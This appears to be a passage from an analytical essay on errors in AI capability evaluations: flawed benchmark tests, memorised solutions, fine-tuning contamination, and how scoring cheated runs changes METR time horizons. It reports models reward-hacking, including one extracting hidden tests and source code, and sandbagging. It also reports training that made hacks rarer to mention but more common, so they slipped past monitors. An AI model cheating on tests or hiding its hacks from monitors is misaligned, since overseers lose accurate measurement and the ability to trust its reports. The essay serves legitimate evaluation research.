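Medical researchers describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects (1 − b), and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears (1 − a). When a test measures a quantity such as the level of a protein, both depend heavily on the threshold for a positive result, as Jones, Gatsonsis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Quantifying how diagnostic test accuracy depends on threshold in a meta‐analysis*. In *Faecal calprotectin to detect inflammatory bowel disease*, a review of one such test, raising the threshold to 100 micrograms per gram lowered sensitivity and raised specificity for every clinical question.

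The trade-off can also explain differences between studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* compared five AI models that detect heart failure or a weak left ventricle from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 65%, while another had 82% and 77%. Across the studies, the correlation between sensitivity and specificity was −0.86 on a transformed scale. The reviewers concluded that the models differed mainly in where their developers had set the threshold, and much less in how well they told ill people from healthy ones.

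Comparisons between studies don't always show this pattern. In the same review, the correlation was near zero across models that detected different heart conditions. *Diagnostic accuracy of presepsin for sepsis in adult patients* combined 11 sets of results for a blood marker and found no clear sign that the choice of threshold explained their differences. *Meta-DiSc*, which describes software for this kind of analysis, warns that differences in patients or settings can also produce a correlation. The medical evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that moving the threshold of one test reduces one type of error and increases the other. Comparing different tests may hide this trade-off.

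*Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses* describes a similar way to make errors cancel in medicine, called "prevalence matching". Researchers would choose a questionnaire's cut-off so that the number of people who score above it equals the number who have depression. The paper found no examples of researchers doing this. Like a pass mark tuned on one model, the cut-off would give the wrong prevalence in a population where depression was more or less common.

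Correcting for the cut-off is not easy either. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* applied a statistical correction, but its estimate of how many people had major depression still fell from 16.1% with a cut-off of 5 to 4.8% with a cut-off of 15. A successful correction would have given similar estimates at both. The questionnaire's published specificity figures did not fit the surveyed population, the same problem Fiedler found with graders.

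### Tests that are both too strict and too lenient

A badly written test can increase both the errors that raise scores and those that lower them, unlike a change in the pass mark. OpenAI found many such tests when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended to other developers months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

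An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed a view before seeing the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

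The faults fell mainly into four groups. Some tests demanded implementation details that the instructions did not mention. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults cause false fails. In the fourth group, tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes could pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

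The engineers also often gave one task several labels. Suppose a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, and otherwise checks only that the function returns something. The test will fail a complete fix that uses a different name and pass an incomplete one that uses the right name. If a benchmark has many tasks like this, D and U can both be large, and making the tests stricter or more lenient won't solve the problem.

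An independent audit, the LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse*, suggests that lenient tests may be even more common. It appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, and examined 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude. Leniency was the most common problem with the tests. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The post also found a test that required a wrong answer, because the task's makers had copied it from a version of the program that still had a bug. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failures, so it was more likely to flag tests that were too strict.

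OpenAI's own figures imply that models pass some tasks they ought to fail. The best model on the public tasks passed 80.3% and failed 19.7%. According to the engineers, 24.7% of the tasks had a main fault that can make correct solutions fail. Even if all the model's failures were on those tasks, it must still have passed some of them, amounting to at least 5% of the benchmark. With the agents' lower counts, the minimum is 3.6%. Models may have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the surrounding code, looked them up or remembered them.

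OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) instead tried to repair the benchmark, using AI audits, engineers' decisions, and fresh solutions written without reference to the originals. It fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. This is closer to improving the grader than to moving the pass mark, because it both dealt with tests that rejected correct work and made the tests harder to exploit. The leading systems now solve almost every task. The new version's locked protocol stops models from looking up answers during the test, but it can't remove solutions they learned in training.

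### How memory supplies a missing detail

OpenAI had already found an overlap between flawed tests and memorised solutions in SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

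In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it recognised type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other function name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

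(The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so this figure doesn't count lenient tests on tasks that models usually pass.)

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning and correctly suggested that it was added in version 4.1 of Django, the program being repaired. The model had evidently learned this from release notes or similar text in its training data. It still had to write a working solution, but it knew a detail that a capable programmer without that memory would have missed.

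The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. Memorisation may not explain all of them, since a model can also guess a likely name. OpenAI published this one example but no breakdown.

To find out how widespread such memorisation is, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution, so a second model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some solutions or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 produced one exact fix from a short hint, Opus quoted a comment from the original code, and Gemini reproduced a fix from the task's ID alone.

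In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts revealed each task's description to a model bit by bit, without giving it access to the program, and checked whether it produced correct details they had not yet revealed. They found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model tested. On more than 18%, the model could recall parts of the fix or the tests, which would help with a flawed task.

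Other benchmarks give mixed results. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked agents to build whole programs from specifications and measured how much of their code appeared in the original programs by comparing sequences of 12 code fragments. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks, but eight other models never did. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that passing solutions did not closely resemble the official ones, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely. But low similarity does not rule out help from memory on a flawed test, because a model can write almost all of its own code and still benefit from remembering a single name.

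### When two faults nearly cancel

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. On 80 of them the tests are sound, and on the other 20 they reject correct solutions that lack some unstated detail. A model can solve 68 of the 80 sound tasks and 17 of the 20 flawed ones, so its capability is 85. Without memory of the missing details, it scores 68. If it remembers enough of them to pass 15 of the 17 flawed tasks it can solve, it scores 83.

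| | No memory of the details | Memory of the details |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks sound | 85 | 85 |
| 20 tasks flawed | 68 | 83 |

The flawed tests appear to lower the model's score by 17 points and memory appears to raise it by 15, leaving it only 2 points below the true score. The second error depends on the first, because memory adds those 15 points only when the tests are flawed. With sound tests, knowing the details would add nothing, since the model could solve those tasks anyway. An evaluator could still mistake the two for independent errors that happen to cancel.

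This example has no upward error under the definitions of D and U. The 15 passes depend on contamination, but they are on tasks within the model's capability, so contamination reduces D from 17 to 2. U would rise only if the model passed tasks beyond its capability by recalling whole solutions. If it did this on 6 of the 15 such tasks, the score would be 89, with D at 2 and U at 6.

The errors no longer nearly cancel on fresh tasks. If the evaluator writes 100 new tasks with the same share of flawed tests, the model has no memorised solutions to use and scores 68 again, 17 points below its capability. Anyone who compared this with the old score of 83 might conclude that contamination had inflated the old score by 15 points, although 83 was much closer to the model's capability.

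It also disappears for a model that never saw the benchmark in training. An equally capable unexposed model scores 68 on the original tasks, so the exposed model seems 15 points better. Even a weaker exposed model can score higher than the unexposed one. If it can solve 60 of the sound tasks and 15 of the flawed ones, and remembers the details for 13 of those 15, it scores 73. That is 5 points above the unexposed model, whose true capability is 10 points higher.

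The numbers are invented, but OpenAI reports evidence of the mechanism. It found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, because training had given them information that the flawed tests required. It did not publish separate pass rates for flawed and sound tasks, or compare models that had seen the problems with models that had not, so the size of the effect is unknown.

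### Does fine-tuning add contamination?

Evaluators sometimes deliberately fine-tune a model on a small set of examples similar to the test, because this further training is one of the strongest ways to elicit a capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the full ability without the password. But those demonstrations resemble the test, so the training may also teach the model how to pass it.

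Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that fine-tuning a model on a single demonstration could do more than recover a hidden ability. In one model, the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised the score on a set of hacking puzzles by 13 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 35. Some models that were hiding nothing also improved. In tic-tac-toe, most models came close to winning every game. The opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat winning moves memorised from the demonstration, and their gains showed little about skill at the game.

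Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, argue that some models score badly because they are unfamiliar with a task's format, and that models should therefore be trained before they are tested. Their method trains a model on one labelled example and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. On mathematics problems, several specially trained models initially led their common base model by 27 points on average. After all the models, including the base model, received the extra training, the lead almost vanished, though one family of models kept some of its advantage.

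Wang and Heckel checked for memorisation by training models on half of a benchmark and testing them on both halves. The models did almost equally well on each half, so they had not just learned the training questions. This is good evidence that the original scores were too low, at least for mathematics problems of this kind.

But a model can learn the style of a benchmark without memorising its questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark, with worked answers. Some copies were exact, and others had the same underlying problem in a different form. The researchers then tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark.

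| Training data | Score before | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| MBPP (short programs), exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, rewritten copies | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

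On MuSR, Olmo 3's score rose by over 20 points on both halves, so a check like Wang and Heckel's would have found no problem. Yet the model did no better on a related set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, which weakens the evidence because a modest improvement might not have been visible. The ZebraLogic result has another flaw, since about half of its questions were already in Olmo 3's training data.

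On MBPP, training on exact copies helped mainly with the questions they duplicated, which is ordinary memorisation. Training on rewritten copies raised scores on both halves of MBPP by similar amounts, and also raised scores on HumanEval, the related programming benchmark, by almost 12 points. At least some of that training seems to have taught or brought out a more general skill.

The 20 points on MuSR belong in D or U depending on what the test is for. The original score was about 20 points too low if the test is meant to measure what a model can do on MuSR-style questions after some practice. But if it is meant to measure reasoning in general, the original score may have been about right and the new one 20 points too high. Fine-tuning can therefore replace a large downward error with a large upward one, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether it has.

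Much smaller amounts also have an effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that, for any given MBPP question, about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples were close equivalents. When they added MuSR equivalents to ordinary fine-tuning data at this rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained without them. For Olmo 3, more than half of that difference came from a decline in the model it was compared with. Training on texts that only resembled a benchmark's questions did not help on MuSR or MBPP, and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. Loosely related examples may therefore avoid contamination but also do little to elicit a model's capabilities.

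*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become in the wrong hands. OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking challenges from school, college and uncategorised sets. As a precaution, it reported no fine-tuned scores on the school and college challenges and kept a professional set for the final test. It also removed overlapping challenges from Cybench before using it to decide when to stop training, and blocked websites with published solutions. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional set, but the difference was within the margin of error.

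This makes it unlikely that the training caused a large upward error, but the small gain does not prove that D was small. The professional challenges were harder than the training ones, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data covered only some of the relevant skills. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which more hacking examples might not fix.

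The same study found much larger gains in biology, mainly because the fine-tuned model stopped refusing questions and used the web better. Training and testing were less clearly separated there. Gryphon Scientific helped create training exercises on practical laboratory knowledge and also helped create two of the tests. OpenAI also designed some of the training data to make the model better at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a skill that another test measured. An attacker could train the model in the same way, so a real gain from this training belongs in C. But if the model mainly learned to answer one company's style of question, the gain belongs in U, and higher scores on those tests don't show which of the two happened.

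## How correcting one error creates the other

An evaluator who finds that a model cheated on a task usually marks the run as a failure. This removes an unearned pass, but nobody knows whether an honest attempt would have succeeded. If it would have, the false pass was not inflating the score, and marking it as a failure adds to the downward error D.

### A cheated run is missing data

Suppose a model gets one run at each of 100 tasks. It passes 40 and fails 40 without cheating, and passes the other 20 by cheating. An evaluator who counts the cheating runs as failures gets a score of 40%. One who discards them gets 50%, because 40 of the remaining 80 runs are passes. One who counts them as passes gets 60%.

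Which score is right depends on how many of the 20 tasks the model would have passed if it had worked honestly. If this number is k and the test has no other errors, the capability is 40 + k. The table gives the net error of each score, in percentage points.

| Treatment of cheats | Score | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 40% | 0 | −4 | −10 | −20 |
| Discard | 50% | +10 | +6 | 0 | −10 |
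| Pass | 60% | +20 | +16 | +10 | 0 |

Scoring the cheated tasks as failures adds k points to the downward error D, while scoring them as passes adds 20 − k points to the upward error U. Discarding them adds no error only if k is 10, meaning that the model would have done as well on the cheated tasks as it did on the others.

k can be large. When Anthropic reran 11 BrowseComp problems with the leaked answers blocked, its team of agents still solved eight, and Fable 5.1 passed two thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated. At those rates k would be about 13 to 15, and failing every cheat would cause a larger error than passing every cheat.

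A test of whether a model can do something dangerous has a different purpose from an exam, where disqualifying cheats makes sense because it deters cheating and is fair to the other candidates. If the model breaks the rules on its only chance to show the capability, the evaluator learns little from that about whether the model has it.

Cheating can also lower a score even when the evaluator corrects nothing. If a model uses its run to try an exploit that doesn't work, the test records an ordinary failure, even if the model could have done the task honestly. Evaluators will not find this part of D by searching for cheated passes.

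### Why discarding is not neutral

Discarding neither rewards nor punishes the model, but it changes which tasks the score covers. Suppose half of the 100 tasks are easy and half are hard, and most of the cheating happens on the hard ones.

| | Honest passes | Honest failures | Cheats | Pass rate in honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy tasks | 36 | 12 | 2 | 75% |
| 50 hard tasks | 4 | 28 | 18 | 12.5% |
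| All 100 tasks | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Of the 80 honest runs, 48 are on easy tasks, so discarding the cheated runs raises the share of easy tasks from 50% to 60%. If the model had attempted the cheated tasks honestly and done as well as on others of the same difficulty, it would have passed about 1.5 more easy tasks and 2.25 more hard ones. Its capability would then be about 44%, making the 50% score about 6 points too high.

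Even 44% may be too high. A model that cheats after its honest attempts fail will cheat on the tasks it finds hardest within each group, so its honest runs will be on the easier ones. The estimate may instead be too low if the model cheats mostly on easy tasks, as models did on ImpossibleBench. The adjustment also needs some honest runs at every level of difficulty, which a test of a strong model may not provide.

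### Three time horizons for one model

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

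Sol's time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheats | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fail (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Pass | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, partly because METR has few tasks long enough to test a model like this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, so a handful of runs largely determines where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

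METR reports that discarding the runs with cheating left it with no data for several informative long tasks. Sol must therefore have cheated on every run of those tasks, leaving no runs from which to estimate how it would have done without cheating. METR then has to extrapolate the curve from the remaining tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If Sol would have failed most of the missing tasks, 71 hours is too high for the same reason that 50% was too high in the example.

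METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It regarded 270 hours as far beyond the range that its tasks can reliably measure. The lowest figure may be too low, because it assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated.

Sol's rank among other models is equally unclear. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheated runs as failures lowers some models' scores more than others, even when the rule applies to all of them. If two models are equally capable and one cheats more often on tasks it could solve without cheating, that model gets the lower score.

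METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of existing models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Cheating may have inflated those scores too, since Sol cheated on 68% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed in Luo and colleagues' comparison. But inflated scores would make Sol look too strong, so they do not undermine METR's conclusion unless cheating inflated the other models' scores even more.

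New runs would help more than counting the old ones differently. METR believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, clearer instructions might produce attempts without cheating on some of the long tasks.

### Two corrections that affect each other

Seven months earlier, METR had faced a milder version of the problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. In its November 2025 report, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then checked for errors that could have raised or lowered the estimate.

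To find cheating, METR had GPT-5 review 385 runs. GPT-5 flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of these as cheating, which METR marked as failures. To find faults in the tasks, METR's staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model. Some failures were genuine, but others happened because a task was ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. METR identified seven problematic tasks and recalculated the horizon without them.

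| | Cheats failed | Cheats passed |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2 h 42 min | About 3 h 50 min |
| Without the 7 faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | About 5 h 15 min |

Removing the faulty tasks raised the horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes by 46 minutes, and counting the cheats as passes raised it by 68 minutes. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give 4 hours 36 minutes. If each change instead multiplied the horizon by a fixed factor (1.28 and 1.42), the result would be 4 hours 55 minutes. The actual figure was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which is more than either.

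The size of the correction for faulty tasks depended on how METR scored cheating. Removing those tasks added 46 minutes to the estimate when cheating counted as a failure and 85 minutes when it counted as a pass. An evaluator who calculated the correction under one rule and applied it under the other would have been off by 39 minutes.

The extra effect may not be real, though. It is only 20 minutes more than the multiplied figure, while the interval for the combined estimate runs from 2 hours to 17.4 hours. METR's rounding also matters, since elsewhere in the report it says that counting cheating runs as failures lowers the estimate from 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. All four estimates share most of their data, so an interval for the excess would probably be narrower than the intervals for the estimates, but METR did not calculate one. The safest reading is that the combined effect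 of the two corrections need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

The 14 runs made up only about 4% of those METR checked, but counting them as passes raised the estimate by around 40% and the top of its interval from about 6 hours to 10.

A time horizon is this sensitive because success rates change slowly with task length. Codex-Max succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks more than five times as long. On a curve this shallow, raising the success rate at a given length from 40% to 60% multiplies the horizon by about 2.7. In the earlier example, counting the cheating attempts as passes rather than failures makes a 20-point difference, which would be enough to do this.

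METR judged that none of these changes would affect its conclusion that the model posed little risk. It also projected that OpenAI's models could reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case, and it considered anything below 20 hours too low for the risks it was studying. Raising the projection in proportion to the combined change would put it above that level, at about 26 hours. That calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it accepts runs that METR regarded as unambiguous cheating, and METR did not claim that danger begins at 20 hours. But it suggests that two modest corrections in the same direction can matter for a forecast even when neither matters much for the current model.

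### Searching only one side

METR warned that its search for faulty tasks was "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked only at failed runs. Like OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, such a search finds false fails and misses false passes. Each mistake it corrects turns a failure into a pass, so the share of tasks passed can only go up. A search for cheating among the passes has the opposite bias, because it can only turn passes into failures. (A time horizon usually moves in the same direction as the pass rate, but not always, as the recalculation for Opus 4.6 showed.)

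Looking harder for one kind of error than the other can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model can do 50 of 100 tasks and also scores 50, because 10 false passes offset 10 false fails. An auditor who checks only the fails and finds eight of the false ones raises the score to 58. One who checks only the passes and finds eight of the false ones lowers it to 42. Either way, the score is now off by eight points, even though each correction was right.

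Looking at both sides is not enough if the auditor looks harder at one of them. Let g be the share of D that the audit finds and removes, and f the share of U. The remaining net error is

(1 − f)U − (1 − g)D.

When the two errors start out equal, this comes to (g − f)D. If each error is 10 points, an audit that finds 80% of the downward error and 30% of the upward error leaves the score 5 points too high. This supports netting, because if the errors roughly cancel, leaving both alone is better than correcting most of one and little of the other. But an evaluator can only know that they cancel by measuring both, which requires an audit that samples passes as well as failures.

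METR's two searches were probably not equally thorough. It expected that removing other spurious failures would raise the time horizon somewhat further, so it did not think it had found them all.

Evaluators often have a good reason to look for errors in only one direction. METR wanted to rule out that it was dramatically underestimating the model, and in all its main checks it looked for ways the estimate could be too low. It gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget ever, and found little benefit beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which did worse than its own. If the time horizon is still too short to cause concern after a search for errors that make it too low, the case for low risk is stronger. But the corrected horizon would be a poor central estimate, because nobody searched as hard for reasons to lower it.

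Comparisons between models can be less affected than individual scores. Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, the same proportion as for Codex-Max, so the relative gap between the two models stayed about the same.

### The best run on every task

METR also wanted to know whether its tasks were hard enough to measure a much stronger model. It constructed an imaginary "composite" agent that matches the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the potentially faulty tasks. Codex-Max's horizon was well below this, so METR argued that its suite could still measure higher scores.

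Combining agents in this way removes much of D, because if one agent fails a task through bad luck or an unsuitable scaffold, another may pass it. But the composite also includes every agent's upward errors. Suppose ten agents each have a 5% chance of an undeserved pass on a task that none of them can do. If these chances are independent, the composite has about a 40% chance of being credited with the task, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

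METR acknowledged this bias, noting that the method picks whichever agent got luckiest on each task after the results are known, and that some of the chosen runs may have involved cheating. It doubted that anyone could build a real composite agent that came close to this performance with one attempt per task.

This weakens METR's use of the composite's 10-hour horizon as a lower bound on the longest horizon that the suite could legitimately measure. If lucky or cheated runs account for some of the 10 hours, the range for legitimate work could be shorter. Even the expanded version of the suite was soon nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February 2026.

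The composite also shows that one correction can have a larger effect on a stronger agent. Removing the suspect tasks raised its horizon by about 56%, compared with 28% for the two real models, GPT-5 and Codex-Max. This is probably because the composite fails very few tasks, so the broken ones make up a larger share of its failures. An evaluator who applied the 28% correction to a much stronger model could therefore correct too little.

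### Cheating that the monitor misses

Some of the newest models appear to cheat so rarely that how evaluators treat cheating would hardly matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a December 2026 benchmark of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan. It puts the rate of reward hacking at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for other current models, with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

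A low rate is only reassuring if the evaluator can detect most of the cheating. METR tested the GPT-5 monitor from the Codex-Max evaluation on cheats that other models had committed earlier, and it caught 95% of them. If it did as well on Codex-Max, it missed about one cheat beyond the 14 confirmed. But the 95% comes from cheats that had already been discovered, which are probably easier to spot. If the monitor caught only half, it missed another 14. If those were successful runs on similar tasks, marking them as failures could cut the horizon again by roughly a quarter, to about 2 hours.

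Of the 27 runs the monitor flagged, 13 were not real cheats, so an evaluator who automatically failed every flagged run could have turned up to 13 honest passes into failures. METR avoided this by having people check each flagged run. An evaluator with thousands of flagged runs may have to rely on the monitor alone, and then the monitor's threshold trades U against D, just as a grader's pass mark does.

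Monitors may also be better at finding cheating than sandbagging. METR also used GPT-5 to look for sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, and all seven runs it flagged were false alarms. The monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, compared with 95% of known cheats. These figures come from different sets of examples, so the difference is only suggestive. If it holds in real evaluations, correcting everything the monitor finds will remove a larger share of U than of the part of D that comes from sandbagging.

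Detection can get worse as models improve. In one METR experiment, agents worked on an ordinary software task and a secret side task while another model reviewed their actions. The reviewer's ability to detect the side tasks depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a catch rate measured on one generation of agents may not apply to the next. A monitor can also do worse with more evidence. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a monitor in a UK AISI test missed 19% of violations when it saw only the agent's actions and 51% when it also saw the agent's full reasoning.

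Training can make cheating harder to detect without making it less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). But features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

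Suppose an evaluator had used a monitor that catches every hack the model mentions and no others. Suppose also that the model started with 40 honest passes and 20 cheated ones in 100 tasks, as in the earlier example, and that cheating then rose by 26% because the model cheated on some tasks it would otherwise have failed honestly.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated passes | 20.0 | 25.2 |
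| Detected and marked as failures | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| Undetected | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Corrected score | 42.2 | 49.2 |

The evaluator would see less cheating and a corrected score 7 points higher, although the model's honest work had not improved. If the model could not have solved the cheated tasks honestly, U after correction would have quadrupled. The example simplifies by treating the change in solution features as a change in the number of successful hacks.

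Google's finding comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the report saying that Google avoids training directly against its monitors to keep them useful.

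A fall in detected cheating is therefore stronger evidence of a real decline when the detector relies on what the model did, such as opening a planted file, than when it relies on what the model wrote about it. In its evaluation of Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

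## Measuring the two errors together

To learn how D and U vary together, an evaluator has to look for both in the same runs and deliberately change the set-up.

### A paired experiment

The evaluator runs the same tasks under a baseline set-up and several variants. Most variants change only one choice, such as the budget, web access or the number of attempts, so that its effect can be identified. A few should combine changes, because faults can interact, as the lenient grader and the faulty scaffold did. The benchmark's grader marks every run. Auditors then judge a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures from each set-up, working more slowly and carefully than the grader. They should not know which set-up produced a run or how the grader marked it.

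Each task needs several runs in each set-up, because one run can pass or fail by luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. Its results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of them. When they repeated this on 50 of the same tasks, its results varied on 46%, so even five runs may not show how stable a result is.

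Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, ran a similar experiment but varied the prompt instead of the budget. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received a follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer recorded whether each reply made an unsupported claim. By its count, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. When a more careful rater judged the same 300 pairs of replies, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8).

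That distortion equals the scorer's net error under one prompt minus its net error under the other. If the net errors had been equal, the comparison would have been right even though both rates were wrong. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The scorer did well on a standard combined measure (0.916 out of 1), while its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. (With 48 replies per prompt, chance could explain much of that range.)

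### Low effort and high effort

Suppose an evaluator runs a 100-task benchmark once with a small budget and once with a large one, and audits every run.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Good work accepted | 46 | 53 |
| Bad work accepted | 4 | 9 |
| Good work rejected | 6 | 5 |
| Bad work rejected | 44 | 33 |
| Score | 50 | 62 |
| All good work | 52 | 58 |
| Net grading error | −2 | +4 |

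The score rises by 12 points, but the amount of good work rises by only 6. The other 6 points come from the net grading error, which moves from −2 to +4.

We can get D and U from the table if we assume that the model's capability is 65 and that all the bad work the grader accepted was on tasks the model can't do. D then falls from 65 − 46 = 19 with low effort to 65 − 53 = 12 with high effort, while U rises from 4 to 9.

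In practice, nobody knows the capability, but the change in D does not depend on it. D is the capability minus the good work accepted. The good work accepted rose by 7, so D fell by 7 whether the capability is 65 or 85. The experiment can therefore show that the errors moved in opposite directions, and by how much, but not how large D is.

The assumption about bad work matters more. If the model could have done all the tasks on which it got a false pass, U would be zero in both set-ups, and D would fall from 15 to 3. Here the paired design helps, because the evaluator can check how the model did on the same task in the other set-up. Suppose the model did three of the nine high-effort false passes properly with low effort. Those three were within its capability, so U is 6 instead of 9, and D is 9 instead of 12. For the rest, the evaluator can block the shortcut and run the task again. (ImpossibleBench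 avoids the question by making honest passes impossible, but for the same reason it can't measure D.)

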